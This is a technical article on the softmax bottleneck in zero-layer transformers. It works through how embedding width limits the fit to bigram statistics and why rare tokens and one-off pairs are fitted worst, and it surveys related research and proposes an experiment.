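A small example shows what happens when the width is slightly too small. Suppose the only current tokens are *San*, *Los*, *New* and *Hong*, all equally common, and the only next tokens are *Francisco*, *Angeles*, *York* and *Kong*. Each current token is followed by its partner with probability 0.97 and by each of the other three with probability 0.01. The conditional entropy of the next token given the current one is 0.168 nats.

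In every column of the log table, the partner's entry exceeds the other three by log 97, or 4.575. After centring, the partner's entry is 3.431 and the others are −1.144. The centred table has rank 3, so three is the smallest number of dimensions that can represent it exactly.

In three dimensions, the rows of W_U can be the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every corner is equally far from every other:

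- *Francisco*: (1, 1, 1)
- *Angeles*: (1, −1, −1)
- *York*: (−1, 1, −1)
- *Kong*: (−1, −1, 1)

The dot product of a corner with itself is 3, and with any other corner it is −1. If the embedding of *San* is 1.144 times the row for *Francisco*, the logits after *San* are 3.431 for *Francisco* and −1.144 for the rest, as required. The other three embeddings follow the same pattern.

Four points in a plane cannot all be equally far apart. The most even arrangement is a square, with *Francisco* at (1, 0), *Angeles* at (0, 1), *York* at (−1, 0) and *Kong* at (0, −1). If the embedding of *San* is (s, 0), the logits are s for *Francisco*, 0 for *Angeles* and *Kong*, and −s for *York*. The probability of *York* after *San* then cannot be set independently of the other probabilities.

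The best value of s has a simple solution. The sum of the four exponentials is e^s + 2 + e^−s, which factors into (e^(s/2) + e^(−s/2))². With q = 1/(1 + e^−s), the probabilities are q² for *Francisco*, q(1 − q) for each of its neighbours and (1 − q)² for *York*. Seen from its sides instead of its corners, the square amounts to two independent yes-or-no questions, each answered correctly with probability q. *Francisco* gets both right, its neighbours get one right, and *York* gets both wrong. The loss is

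L = −1.96 log q − 0.04 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 1.96/2 = 0.98, or s = log 49 = 3.892. *Francisco* then gets a probability of 0.9604, *Angeles* and *Kong* get 0.0196 each, and *York* gets 0.0004. At its minimum the loss is 0.196, of which 0.028 is excess.

The model still gives the right partner the highest probability every time, and that probability is off by only about one percentage point. The errors are in the unlikely continuations, where the neighbours are about twice as likely as they should be and the opposite corner is 1/25 as likely as it should be. The data don't distinguish *York* from *Kong* after *San*, so which one ends up in the opposite corner depends on the starting values.

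At width 1, each of the four rows of W_U is a single number. A positive embedding gives the highest logit to the token with the largest number and a negative embedding gives it to the token with the smallest, so the two tokens in the middle can never rank first alone. Badreddine and colleagues illustrate the same limit with three objects, for which a width of 1 allows only two of the six possible rankings. A token that never ranks first alone has a probability of at most 1/2. The loss after the two cities whose partners are in the middle is therefore at least 0.97 × log 2 = 0.67, which is four times the entropy.

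### Why the trained product is not a truncated SVD

The standard way to find the best low-rank approximation of a matrix is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a singular value that measures its size. Eckart and Young (1936), in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*, proved that keeping the d largest pieces gives the smallest sum of squared errors of any rank-d approximation. This sum gives every entry of the table equal weight.

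Training doesn't arrive at the truncated SVD of the log table, even in the city example. The uncentred log table has one singular value of 13.85 and three of 4.57. The largest belongs to the all-ones direction, so a truncated SVD of rank 2 would use one of its two dimensions for a direction that has no effect on the predictions.

Centring the table first removes this problem but leaves another. The centred table has three equal singular values of 4.57, so the SVD doesn't determine which one to drop. One possible result is the same square as before, with s = 2.287 instead of 3.892. The table compares the predictions after *San*.

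| Model | Francisco | Angeles | York | Kong | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 3 | 0.9700 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Width 2, lowest-loss square | 0.9604 | 0.0196 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.028 |
| Width 2, truncated SVD | 0.8241 | 0.0837 | 0.0085 | 0.0837 | 0.117 |

The squared logit errors in this column sum to 5.2 for the SVD, half the 10.4 for the lowest-loss square, but the SVD's excess loss is four times as large. The SVD makes all four errors the same size, 1.14. In the lowest-loss square, the error is 2.75 for *York*, which follows *San* only 1% of the time, and 0.46 for *Francisco*.

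The loss formula explains this difference. Let E_ba = T_ba − log P(b | a) be the error of a logit. Substituting it into softmax gives Q(b | a) = P(b | a) exp(E_ba)/Σ_c P(c | a) exp(E_ca), and the KL divergence after a becomes

KL_a = log Σ_b P(b | a) exp(E_ba) − Σ_b P(b | a) E_ba

If the errors are small, we can expand the exponential and the logarithm. The first-order terms cancel, and the leading term is half the variance of the errors. Averaging over current tokens gives

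excess loss ≈ ½ Σ_a Σ_b P(a, b) (E_ba − Ē_a)²

where Ē_a is the average error in column a, weighted by P(b | a). Subtracting Ē_a reflects the fact that a constant added to a whole column has no effect. The weight of each squared error is P(a, b), the frequency of the pair, so the logit for *San Francisco* has 97 times the weight of the logit for *San York*.

The approximation is accurate only for small errors. For the lowest-loss square, it gives an excess of 0.056, twice the true value of 0.028, because the log-probability of *York* is too low by 3.2. It also can't be used for pairs that never occur, since their target is minus infinity.

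Fitting a low-rank matrix to a target is much harder when each entry has a different weight. Srebro and Jaakkola (2003), in *Weighted Low-Rank Approximations*, show why an SVD, which solves the unweighted problem, generally doesn't solve the weighted one. For fixed W_U, finding the best embeddings is still an ordinary least-squares problem, but each column has its own weights. An SVD needs one set of directions that suits all the columns, and such a set exists if the table of weights has rank one, but not in general.

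Here, the weights have rank one only if P(a, b) = P(a) P(b) for every pair, which means that the current token carries no information about the next. An exact shortcut therefore exists only when there are no bigram statistics to learn. If the associations between tokens are weak, multiplying each entry of the PMI table by √(P(a) P(b)) and then taking the truncated SVD gives approximately the right answer. Some associations, such as *Hong Kong*, are far from weak.

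Uneven weights also mean that gradient descent can get stuck in a poor solution. Without weights, every local minimum of the squared error is also a global one, but Srebro and Jaakkola show that this guarantee fails with uneven weights, even for a rank-one fit to a two-by-two matrix. In practice, they found that gradient methods usually reached the global minimum anyway. With weights, the best fit of rank 3 also need not contain the best fit of rank 2, whereas an SVD goes from rank 2 to rank 3 by adding one piece and leaving the others alone. Widening a zero-layer transformer by one dimension can therefore change everything it has learned in the other dimensions.

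Ignoring the weights can make the approximation much less accurate. Srebro and Jaakkola added noise to 1,000 by 30 matrices of rank three, with a variance that differed between entries by a factor of up to 100, then tried to recover the original matrices. The unweighted SVD's error was generally more than twenty times that of the weighted method. This comparison favours the weighted method because they knew the true matrix and set the weights to match the noise. For language, the cross-entropy loss already contains the weights, so there is no need to choose them.

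### When a small width is enough but hard to use

A table's rank is a poor guide to how hard the table is to learn. Suppose every token has exactly one possible successor, and no two tokens share one. The probability table then has a single 1 in each row and column, so its rank is V, the highest possible. Yet a model of width 2 can approximate this table as closely as we like. The theorem of Yang and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that no probability is zero.

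With two dimensions, a model can give each token's successor a probability close to 1. The V rows of W_U are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each token has an embedding of length R that points at its successor. The successor's logit is R, and a next token at an angle θ from it has a lower logit, R cos θ, so the successor's probability approaches 1 as R grows. Godey and Artzi prove more generally that a model with two dimensions can give the most likely next token its correct probability to any precision, however large the vocabulary.

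However, R has to be very large when many tokens share the circle. The successor's nearest neighbours are at an angle of 2π/V from it, so their logits are lower than the successor's by R(1 − cos(2π/V)), or about 2π²R/V². For V = 50,000, this gap is about 8 × 10⁻⁹ R.

| Vocabulary size | Gap to nearest neighbour, as a fraction of R | R needed for a probability of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 28 |
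| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 270,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.000000008 | 670 million |

A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. At that precision, the successor and its closest neighbours on the circle would have the same logit, and no value of R would separate them.

More dimensions solve this problem at widths far below V. In 768 dimensions, 50,000 random directions are all nearly at right angles to one another. If the rows of W_U have length 1 and point in random directions, an embedding of length 16 is enough to give the successor a probability of about 99%. For this table, the other 766 dimensions keep the weights at an ordinary size.

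Small cases also work in practice. In the January 2026 blog post *Bigram 1*, Liu trained a small model on walks around a circle of numbered points, each of which was a token. When the walk always moved one step to the right, a model of width 2 reached zero loss, or a perplexity of 1. The embeddings it learned depended on the starting values, and many arrangements worked equally well. Liu doesn't give the number of points for this run, but the first experiment in the post used 10, and arranging 10 points in a circle needs no extreme weights.

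Liu's model has tied weights and one attention layer, so it is not strictly a zero-layer transformer. But it takes only one token at a time as input, so attention reduces to a fixed matrix between the embedding and the unembedding. Liu includes this matrix because without it, tied weights would let each token predict only itself. The logits are still a product that passes through d dimensions, so their rank is at most d.

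When the walk could go left or right with equal probability, width 2 was no longer enough. The best possible perplexity is 2, but Liu's model only got down to about 3 on a circle of 10 points. Spacing the tokens evenly around a circle in their natural order would do even worse, with a lowest possible perplexity of about 4.3. An embedding that points towards both neighbours of point 5 also points at 5 itself, which lies between them, so the model can't make 4 and 6 likely without also making 5 likely. The embeddings that Liu's model learned were less regular. Some neighbouring numbers lay close together, but the overall arrangement was inconsistent.

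Four dimensions were enough for walks on 10, 100 and even 1,000 points. One arrangement that would work puts the even-numbered points on a circle in two dimensions and the odd-numbered points on a circle in the other two. Every step goes from an even number to an odd one or the reverse, so the embedding of 5 can point midway between 4 and 6 on the even circle, which doesn't include 5. Liu found the trained embeddings hard to interpret and hypothesizes that a walk with k possible next points might need 2k dimensions.

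Large vocabularies can be hard to learn even with hundreds of dimensions. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which each text is a single repeated symbol, so the next token is always the same as the current one. They trained a transformer of width 576 on 41 million tokens of this language, with vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Two dimensions would be enough in theory, but training became harder as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest size the model did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. In sample outputs, the model repeated its starting symbol correctly with a vocabulary of 16,384 symbols but soon drifted to other symbols with 32,768.

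They attribute the difficulty to the narrow output layer, which compresses the training signal on its way back into the network. The same compression occurs in a zero-layer transformer. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, a small step of gradient descent changes T by −η(G W_EᵀW_E + W_U W_UᵀG), where η is the step size. Each term has rank at most d, so the change has rank at most 2d, even if the ideal correction −ηG has a much higher rank. However, part of the difficulty may simply be a lack of examples. The amount of text was fixed, so each symbol occurred about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times in the largest.

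In a more realistic experiment, Godey and Artzi trained eight language models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens of web text. All eight had the same layers, 4,096 dimensions wide, but the last layer's output passed through a bottleneck of between 32 and 4,096 dimensions before it reached a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Each wider bottleneck gave a lower loss. The model with the widest bottleneck needed only 700 million tokens to reach the final loss of the model with the narrowest. Models with narrower bottlenecks could express fewer distributions and also received a more compressed training signal, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to their higher loss.

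## How many dimensions do real next-token statistics need?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how a zero-layer transformer's excess loss falls with width on the bigrams of a real corpus. The nearest evidence comes from synthetic tables, tables of longer contexts and full transformers. One measurement suggests that text needs more than 10,000 dimensions, while another suggests that 2,560 are plenty.

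### Synthetic tables of known rank

In the January 2026 blog post *Bigram 3*, Liu trained an embedding and an unembedding matrix on bigram tables of known rank. To make each table, Liu multiplied a random V by R matrix by a random R by V matrix, divided the product by √R to keep its entries at the same scale for any R, and applied softmax to get next-token probabilities. The frequency of each token is its long-run share of text generated from the table. The lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy, which can be calculated directly from the table.

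With V = 10 and R = 3, the loss reached this floor at a width of about 3 and stayed above it at smaller widths. The rank theorem predicts this, because centring a random table of rank 3 leaves its rank at 3.

With V = 100 and R = 20, Liu tried widths from 1 to 20. The excess loss fell roughly as 1/width, so doubling the width about halved it. This pattern has to break down at width 20, where the model can match the table exactly and have no excess loss. Widths from 1 to 20 are also a short range for establishing a power law.

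These random tables differ from language. If the random entries are standard normal, the entropy of the next token is about ln V − ½. For a vocabulary of 100 tokens, that is 4.1 nats, compared with 4.6 for a uniform guess, so the model can reduce its loss by only about half a nat. All the tokens are also roughly equally common, and no small set of directions dominates the table. Liu suggests giving the directions unequal weights, or making the logits larger so that the next token is more predictable, but leaves both for future work.

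### Why the loss might fall as 1/width

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found the same rule in a different model. Ziming Liu also wrote the blog post. The toy network in the paper compresses a list of n features into m dimensions and then reconstructs the list, with squared error as the loss. Each feature is active only occasionally, some more often than others. If the network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' vectors overlap, which is called superposition.

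With little superposition, the network represents the most common features and ignores the rest, so the loss depends on how common the ignored features are. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. At α = 1.2, halving the loss requires making the network 32 times as wide.

With strong superposition, every feature has a vector and the loss comes from the overlaps between vectors. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions averages 1/m, so the loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. When the frequencies fall very steeply, the loss falls faster than 1/m. Liu and colleagues also found an exponent close to 1 in four families of open language models, although larger models in a family are usually deeper as well as wider.

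A similar argument could apply to bigrams. Suppose that overlaps between the rows of W_U add an error to each logit, with variance proportional to 1/d. The excess loss is about half the weighted variance of these errors, so it would also fall as 1/d, with no particular width at which the model becomes good enough. An excess of 0.1 at width 768 would fall to 0.05 at width 1,536, and to 0.01 only at width 7,680.

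In Liu's random tables, by contrast, the excess can reach zero at width 20, so the two experiments may have similar exponents for different reasons.

### Measurements that suggest a high rank

Yang and colleagues conjectured that natural language has a high rank, and Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tried to measure that rank in *Why do small language models underperform?* They started from the puzzling fact that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse late in training. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the 160-million-parameter model's perplexity rose from 24.6 at its best checkpoint to 32.9 at the end of training. They attributed this "saturation" to the softmax bottleneck because it affected the narrow models.

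One experiment tested how much rank the output layer needs by freezing the other layers of several trained models and training new output layers of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably when the rank was below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. However, the frozen layers had been trained with a full-rank output layer. A model trained with a low-rank output layer from the start might arrange its vectors differently and lose less performance.

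Godey and Artzi later trained 2-billion-parameter models with narrow outputs from the start. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions still raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points, so these models show no threshold at 1,000.

Godey and colleagues also measured text directly in their 2024 study. They counted which tokens follow each four-token context in three datasets, turned the counts into a table of probabilities and computed its singular values. A low-rank approximation with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but it became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

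These figures probably overestimate the width a language model needs, because they describe the rank of the probabilities, whereas the width limits the rank of the logits. Many four-token contexts occur only once in a dataset, so the one token that follows each of them gets a probability of 1. If every context were like this, each next token would have its own singular direction, and the squared singular value would be the number of contexts the token follows. Keeping d dimensions would then mean keeping the d most common next tokens.

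Halving the error means removing three quarters of the squared error, which would take one dimension for each token in the group that follows three quarters of the contexts. The one or two thousand most common English words make up roughly three quarters of ordinary text. The measured figures could therefore reflect little more than how unevenly tokens are distributed. Softmax can approximate a table of single successors in two dimensions, as in the circle example.

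Godey and colleagues also use the singular values of an ideal output layer to bound the extra loss, but they describe the connection as loose. Their results for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model support this, since the loss started to rise only when a low-rank approximation of the output layer had a relative error above 0.6, so even a poor approximation of the matrix can give good predictions.

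### A low-rank fit without the transformer

Izzo tested the rank of the logits without the transformer, using 83,963 contexts from Pythia's training data and the counted distribution of next tokens for each. Izzo gave each context and each next token its own vector of 2,560 numbers, and trained all the vectors to minimise the cross-entropy between the counted distributions and the softmax of the dot products. This is mathematically a zero-layer transformer with whole contexts in place of current tokens.

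The width of 2,560 matches that of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The free fit came far closer to the counted distributions than any trained Pythia model did, including the one with 12 billion parameters. Izzo concludes that the high-rank conjecture does not hold for this sample, and that the softmax bottleneck alone cannot explain the trained models' errors.

Izzo warns that 84,000 contexts are few compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions that a Pythia model makes during training. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the sampled contexts together occur about 254 billion times in the corpus. Still, nobody knows whether the same rank would be enough for many more contexts. This matters less for bigrams, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives only 50,000 contexts, fewer than Izzo sampled.

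The bigger difference is that Izzo's contexts are between 1 and 64 tokens long, and only 6,461 of them are single tokens. Longer contexts often leave little doubt about what comes next. The median entropy in the sample is 0.24 nats, the same as for a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93.5% and 6.5%. A model can approximate such concentrated distributions in few dimensions. The distribution after a common word like *the* is harder to approximate, since many tokens can follow it.

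The width was also large relative to the sample of single tokens. A table with 6,461 columns has a rank of at most 6,461, so 2,560 dimensions are 40% of the maximum. For a full bigram table with 50,000 tokens, they would be only 5%. The sample also has few rare tokens, since more than half of its single tokens occur over a million times in the corpus. A good fit to this sample is encouraging for bigrams, but it doesn't show that 2,560 dimensions, let alone 768, are enough for a full bigram table.

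### Gradients lost in the output layer

If 2,560 dimensions can represent these distributions so well, it is puzzling that a trained transformer of the same width fails to match them. The compressed training signal that Godey and Artzi describe may be part of the reason.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has V entries. To adjust anything below the output layer, backpropagation multiplies this gradient by the transpose of W_U, which leaves only d numbers and removes any component orthogonal to all the columns of W_U. Godey and Artzi measured the removed component in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, and found that its norm was 95–99% of the full gradient's.

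The lost and surviving parts of the gradient are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole. The surviving part therefore has between 14% and 31% of the full length. A random choice of 768 directions in a 50,257-dimensional space would preserve about 12% on average, and wider layers would preserve more, so trained output layers may be little better than random ones at preserving the gradient. Godey and Artzi found that a relatively small number of well-chosen directions could capture 50–70% of it.

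They also compared two ways of changing the logits by the same amount. Moving them along the full gradient reduced the loss by several orders of magnitude more than moving them in the direction that results from adjusting the vectors below the output layer. This difference shrank as the width grew.

It's less clear how much this matters for a zero-layer transformer. Izzo's fit has the same bottleneck, because the gradients for the context vectors pass through the matrix of token vectors, but it still came close to its targets. The compression may slow the training of two matrices, but it evidently doesn't prevent a good fit. Transformers with layers have a harder task, because their compressed gradients must adjust layers that all contexts share. In Izzo's fit each context has its own vector, as each current token does in a zero-layer transformer.

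### What singular values can tell us

One could try to estimate how many dimensions matter from the singular values of a trained model's logits. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) applies this approach to a table that extends beyond the next token. Each row is a piece of text, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. The entries are log-probabilities, centred like those in the log table above.

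For most of the models, the i-th singular value was proportional to 1/i^α, with α slightly above ½ (0.536 for OLMo-7b). When α is above ½, the squares of the singular values have a finite sum, so a fixed number of dimensions captures a given share of that sum, however large the table becomes. Otherwise, the number of dimensions has to grow with the table. In an untrained OLMo-1b, α was 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training.

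But a fixed number of dimensions can still be very large. If the power law for OLMo-7b continued indefinitely, capturing half the total would take about 8,600 dimensions, and 90% would take about 40 trillion. Golowich and colleagues also measured the average KL divergence between the model's predictions and those of low-rank approximations, which is closer to what matters for the loss. This divergence also fell as a power law in the rank, for ranks from 5 to 500.

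These results describe what models learn, and only indirectly the text they learn from. The low rank across longer continuations is a real finding about language models, because it doesn't follow from the limit that the width sets for a single next token, but it doesn't give the rank of a bigram table.

Directions with small singular values can also matter for next-token prediction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, computed the singular directions of the unembedding in ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced each document's component along them with an average over other documents. For comparison, Xu made changes of the same length in random directions. The changes along the directions with the smallest singular values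 moved the logits less than the random changes did, but on average they changed the predictions several times as much.

A singular value weights all tokens equally, whereas the approximation for the excess loss gives likely tokens the most weight. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely. A direction that separates these two words but hardly affects the other tokens has a small singular value, yet it determines which of the two the model gives the higher probability.

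Xu also removed the 5%, 10% or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values. In every model, this raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions. Choosing which directions to remove by their expected effect on the predictions avoided most of this increase. Counting only the large singular values could therefore underestimate how many dimensions a model uses.

The effect is uneven across documents, however. Removing the smallest directions changed the prediction more than removing random ones in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model, and a minority of documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu also didn't retrain the models after removing directions, and a model trained at a smaller width could encode the distinction between "cup" and "glass" in another direction.

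Xu suggests that the pattern may come from how output weights grow in training. If only the gap between seen and unseen tokens keeps growing, as in the theory of Zhao and colleagues, the large singular values might mainly exclude impossible tokens, and the small ones might set the proportions among the possible ones. Xu's data fit this role for the small singular values but don't establish the role of the large ones.

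### The experiment that would settle it

A few studies have used low-rank versions of real word-pair statistics. *Language Modeling with Power Low Rank Ensembles* (2013) approximates the table of bigram counts at different ranks, using a version of KL divergence that preserves the row and column totals. The rank-one model ignores the current word and predicts every next word by its overall frequency, while the full-rank model reproduces the original bigram counts. Intermediate ranks fall between the two, but these are again ranks of the counts, not the logits.

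*Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) predicts that, for the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia, the best number of dimensions is 391 for word2vec and 255 for GloVe, another method for learning word vectors. With too few dimensions, the vectors lose real associations, and with too many, they also fit noise in the counts. More text makes the counts less noisy, so the best number of dimensions rises. These predictions are for preserving relationships between word vectors, and the best number for predicting the next token may be different.

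Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, study a setting closer to next-token prediction. They trained transformers on sequences generated from the bigram statistics of language, and on sequences generated by small transformers with one, two or four layers. The scaling exponents changed steadily as the source became simpler. They also found scaling laws for random walks on graphs whose correlations follow no power law, so a power law in the loss doesn't require one in the data. But these scaling laws are for transformers and don't isolate the effect of width in a bare W_U W_E.

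To isolate it, one could count every pair in a large corpus, calculate the conditional entropy, and train zero-layer transformers of different widths on the same counts. The widths might double at each step, from 16 to 8,192. The main result would be a curve of excess loss against width.

This would take little compute, since the loss depends on the text only through the pair counts. At V = 50,000 and d = 768, computing every logit takes about 2 trillion multiplications. A full training step, including the additions and the gradients, takes about 12 trillion operations. A processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second could do 10,000 steps in about 20 minutes.

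A reliable curve would still need several random starts at each width, because gradient descent can stall in a poor solution. It would also help to start a wider model from the best narrower one, with extra dimensions that initially contribute nothing, so that the wider model begins with the same loss.

Sampling noise is a second problem, because many pairs occur once by chance and a model can use extra dimensions to memorise them. Measuring the loss on a held-out part of the corpus would show when additional width stops capturing patterns that recur. The conditional entropy of the training counts is not the right lower bound for that loss, so it should be compared across widths or with the loss of a smoothed count-based bigram model.

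A third set of models could train on a scrambled table. The scrambling would swap each current token's next tokens for others of similar frequency, with the swaps chosen independently for each column. This would keep each column's probabilities, and so its entropy, but destroy most similarities between columns. If the real table needed far fewer dimensions than the scrambled one, the difference would come from patterns that tokens share, such as grammar. If both needed about the same number, that number would depend mainly on how predictable the individual next tokens are.

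The shape of the main curve would show whether the table needs a definite number of dimensions. If the curve dropped steeply and then stayed flat near zero, the table would have an approximate rank, and making the model wider than that rank would gain little. If the curve fell steadily as 1/width, every extra dimension would help a little, and the number needed would depend on how much excess loss one is willing to accept.

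## Why do rare tokens and one-off pairs suffer first?

A zero-layer transformer predicts rare tokens and unusual pairs badly for two separate reasons. First, a narrow model cannot match the whole bigram table, and its loss is lowest when the largest errors fall on pairs that seldom occur. Second, gradient descent fits rare pairs last, so if training stops early, the model gets them wrong even when it is wide enough to get them right.

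A one-off pair here means an association that no similar tokens share. For example, *Kong* almost always follows *Hong*, but knowing this doesn't help predict what follows *San*.

### What one dimension can do

When errors are small, the excess loss weights each squared logit error in proportion to P(a, b), the pair's share of the text. An error in a pair that makes up one in 10,000 of the text's pairs therefore adds a thousand times as much to the excess loss as an equal error in a pair that makes up one in 10 million. A rare token has low weights throughout its column, where it is the current token, and its row, where it is the next token.

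How well the model fits a pair depends on more than the pair's frequency, because one dimension can serve many pairs. For example, determiners such as *the*, *my* and *this* often come before nouns. A vocabulary with 100 determiners, counting capitalised versions, and 20,000 nouns has 2 million possible determiner-noun pairs. If one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for every determiner and 0 for every other token, and the matching coordinate of W_U is s for every noun and 0 for every other token, their product adds s to the logits of all 2 million pairs and leaves the others unchanged.

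One-to-one pairs are much more expensive. Take n current tokens, each with its own partner, and suppose that all the pairs are equally strong and that only the partners can come next. The centred log table then has n − 1 equal singular values, just as the four city names had three. An exact fit needs n − 1 dimensions, and each captures only 1/(n − 1) of the pattern, measured by the sum of squares. With 1,001 pairs, one dimension captures 0.1%. (If other tokens can also come next, the pairs need n dimensions.)

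To illustrate the effect on the loss with invented but plausible numbers, suppose determiners make up 10% of the text, and nouns are 60% of the tokens after a determiner but only 20% of tokens overall. A model that predicts a noun 20% of the time everywhere has an average loss 0.044 nats higher than one that predicts nouns at the correct rate both after determiners and after other tokens.

For comparison, take 1,000 pairs like *Hong Kong*. The first and second halves of each pair both occur once in 100,000 tokens, and the second follows the first 97% of the time. A model that predicts the second half only from its overall frequency incurs about 11 nats of extra loss each time the first half appears. But the first half is so rare that each pair adds only 0.00011 nats to the average loss.

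| Pattern | Cost of leaving it out | Dimensions for an exact fit | Gain per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner, then noun | 0.044 | 1 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 pairs like *Hong Kong* | 0.11 | about 1,000 | 0.00011 |

The thousand names together matter more than twice as much as the rule about nouns. But a dimension used for the rule matters 400 times as much as one used for the names, so a narrow model does best if it learns the rule and leaves out the names.

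The factor of 400 is an upper estimate, because a thousand pairs can fit in far fewer than a thousand dimensions if their directions overlap slightly. The first errors then appear in the unlikely continuations, as with the four cities in a plane, while the correct partner is still ranked most likely.

A narrow model therefore keeps frequent pairs, along with rare ones that follow a common pattern. It can still treat a rare noun such as *zither* as a noun, because it already has directions for what follows nouns. But it loses whatever distinguishes *zither* from other nouns.

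### How frequency divides up the width

Word frequencies are very uneven. Zipf's law states that the k-th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that followed the law exactly, the most frequent token would make up 8.8% of the text and the rarest less than two tokens in a million. The 40,000 rarest tokens together would still make up 14%.

In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) worked out how a bigram model of limited width divides its capacity among tokens with such frequencies. Their model gives each current token a fixed random embedding and fits only the output matrix, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. They solve for the best output matrix directly, so incomplete training doesn't affect the result.

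For a current token that occurs c times, the model captures on average a share c/(c + μ) of its column of the bigram table, measured by squared size. The constant μ is set so that the shares of all tokens sum to the model's width. In a model of width 768, the shares therefore sum to 768, and each frequent token has a share close to 1. Solving for μ with 50,000 tokens that follow an exact Zipf law gives the following shares.

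| Frequency rank of current token | Share of the text | Share of its column captured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.88% | 93% |
| 129 | 0.068% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.0088% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.00088% | 1.3% |
| 50,000 | 0.00018% | 0.3% |

The 129 most common tokens make up almost half the text but account for only about 12% of the remaining error. Overall, 52% of the error that a full table would remove remains at width 768. Doubling the width reduces this to 45%, a much slower improvement than the halving that Liu found in random tables.

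Enoch and Dohmatob tested their theory on samples of two real corpora, WikiText-2 and OpenWebText2, with vocabularies of up to 33,277 and 50,257 tokens. Token frequencies in both fell slightly more slowly than Zipf's law predicts, with an exponent of about 0.94 instead of 1. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curves and reached zero once the width equalled the vocabulary size.

This comes close to measuring how width limits a zero-layer transformer on real text, but random embeddings seriously limit the model. The determiners don't all point in one direction, so the model can't save space by using the patterns they share. Training can align them, and this kind of sharing probably helps rare tokens most because they have so little capacity of their own. The shares in the table therefore describe the effect of frequency alone.

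*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) examines how trained vectors exploit shared patterns. Its network compresses a list showing which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, then reconstructs the list. Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping vectors, so each helped reconstruct the others. As the width grew, some groups of words separated before others. The vectors for the names of the months became almost perpendicular to one another while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped.

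"Beatles" was too infrequent to get a nearly independent dimension. The network reconstructed it fairly well in real passages, because related words such as the band members' surnames pointed to it, but barely recovered it when it was the only word in the input.

A zero-layer transformer always takes a single token as its input, so neighbouring words can't make up for a poor embedding. The comparison with Prieto and colleagues' network is limited, because that network trained on whole passages and might have arranged its vectors differently if trained on single words.

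### Losses on rare words in full transformers

No one seems to have published a zero-layer transformer's losses broken down by token frequency. For full transformers, *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that loss, accuracy and learning speed all improve steadily as tokens become more frequent. Weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each training step, raised the loss on rare tokens considerably and left the loss on frequent ones almost unchanged. This is probably because a rare token's weights shrink at every step, but the data push them back up only when that token occurs.

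*Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compares models with different vocabulary sizes. With a larger vocabulary, the loss fell on the 2,500 most frequent words and rose on the 20,000 rarest. The average loss still fell, because frequent words dominate it. This happened both in an 85-million-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens and in a 450-million-parameter model trained on 10 billion.

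Both results are consistent with tokens competing for limited width, but also with the model not having trained enough on rare tokens. A larger vocabulary leaves fewer examples of each rare token and changes how words split into tokens. Experiments on full transformers therefore confirm that rare tokens do worse, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from width.

### How frequency slows training

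The effect of training time is easier to isolate in a model with no width limit. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) analyses such a model, whose parameters are a single V by V matrix of predicted probabilities. It has no softmax, and its loss is the squared error. The best matrix is the bigram table, which counting would give directly, but the model is useful because exact formulas describe its training.

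They assume that token frequencies follow a power law, with Zipf's law as the main case, and that the next-token probabilities after each token, sorted from largest to smallest, follow the same law. Different tokens can have different likely successors, but all the sorted distributions have the same shape.

If gradient descent starts from zero with a suitable step size, each step multiplies the error in the column of the k-th most frequent token by 1 − 1/k. The error for the second most frequent token halves at every step. For the 1,000th it takes about 700 steps to halve, and for the 50,000th about 35,000. After t steps, the model has roughly learned the t most frequent tokens and has hardly started on the rest.

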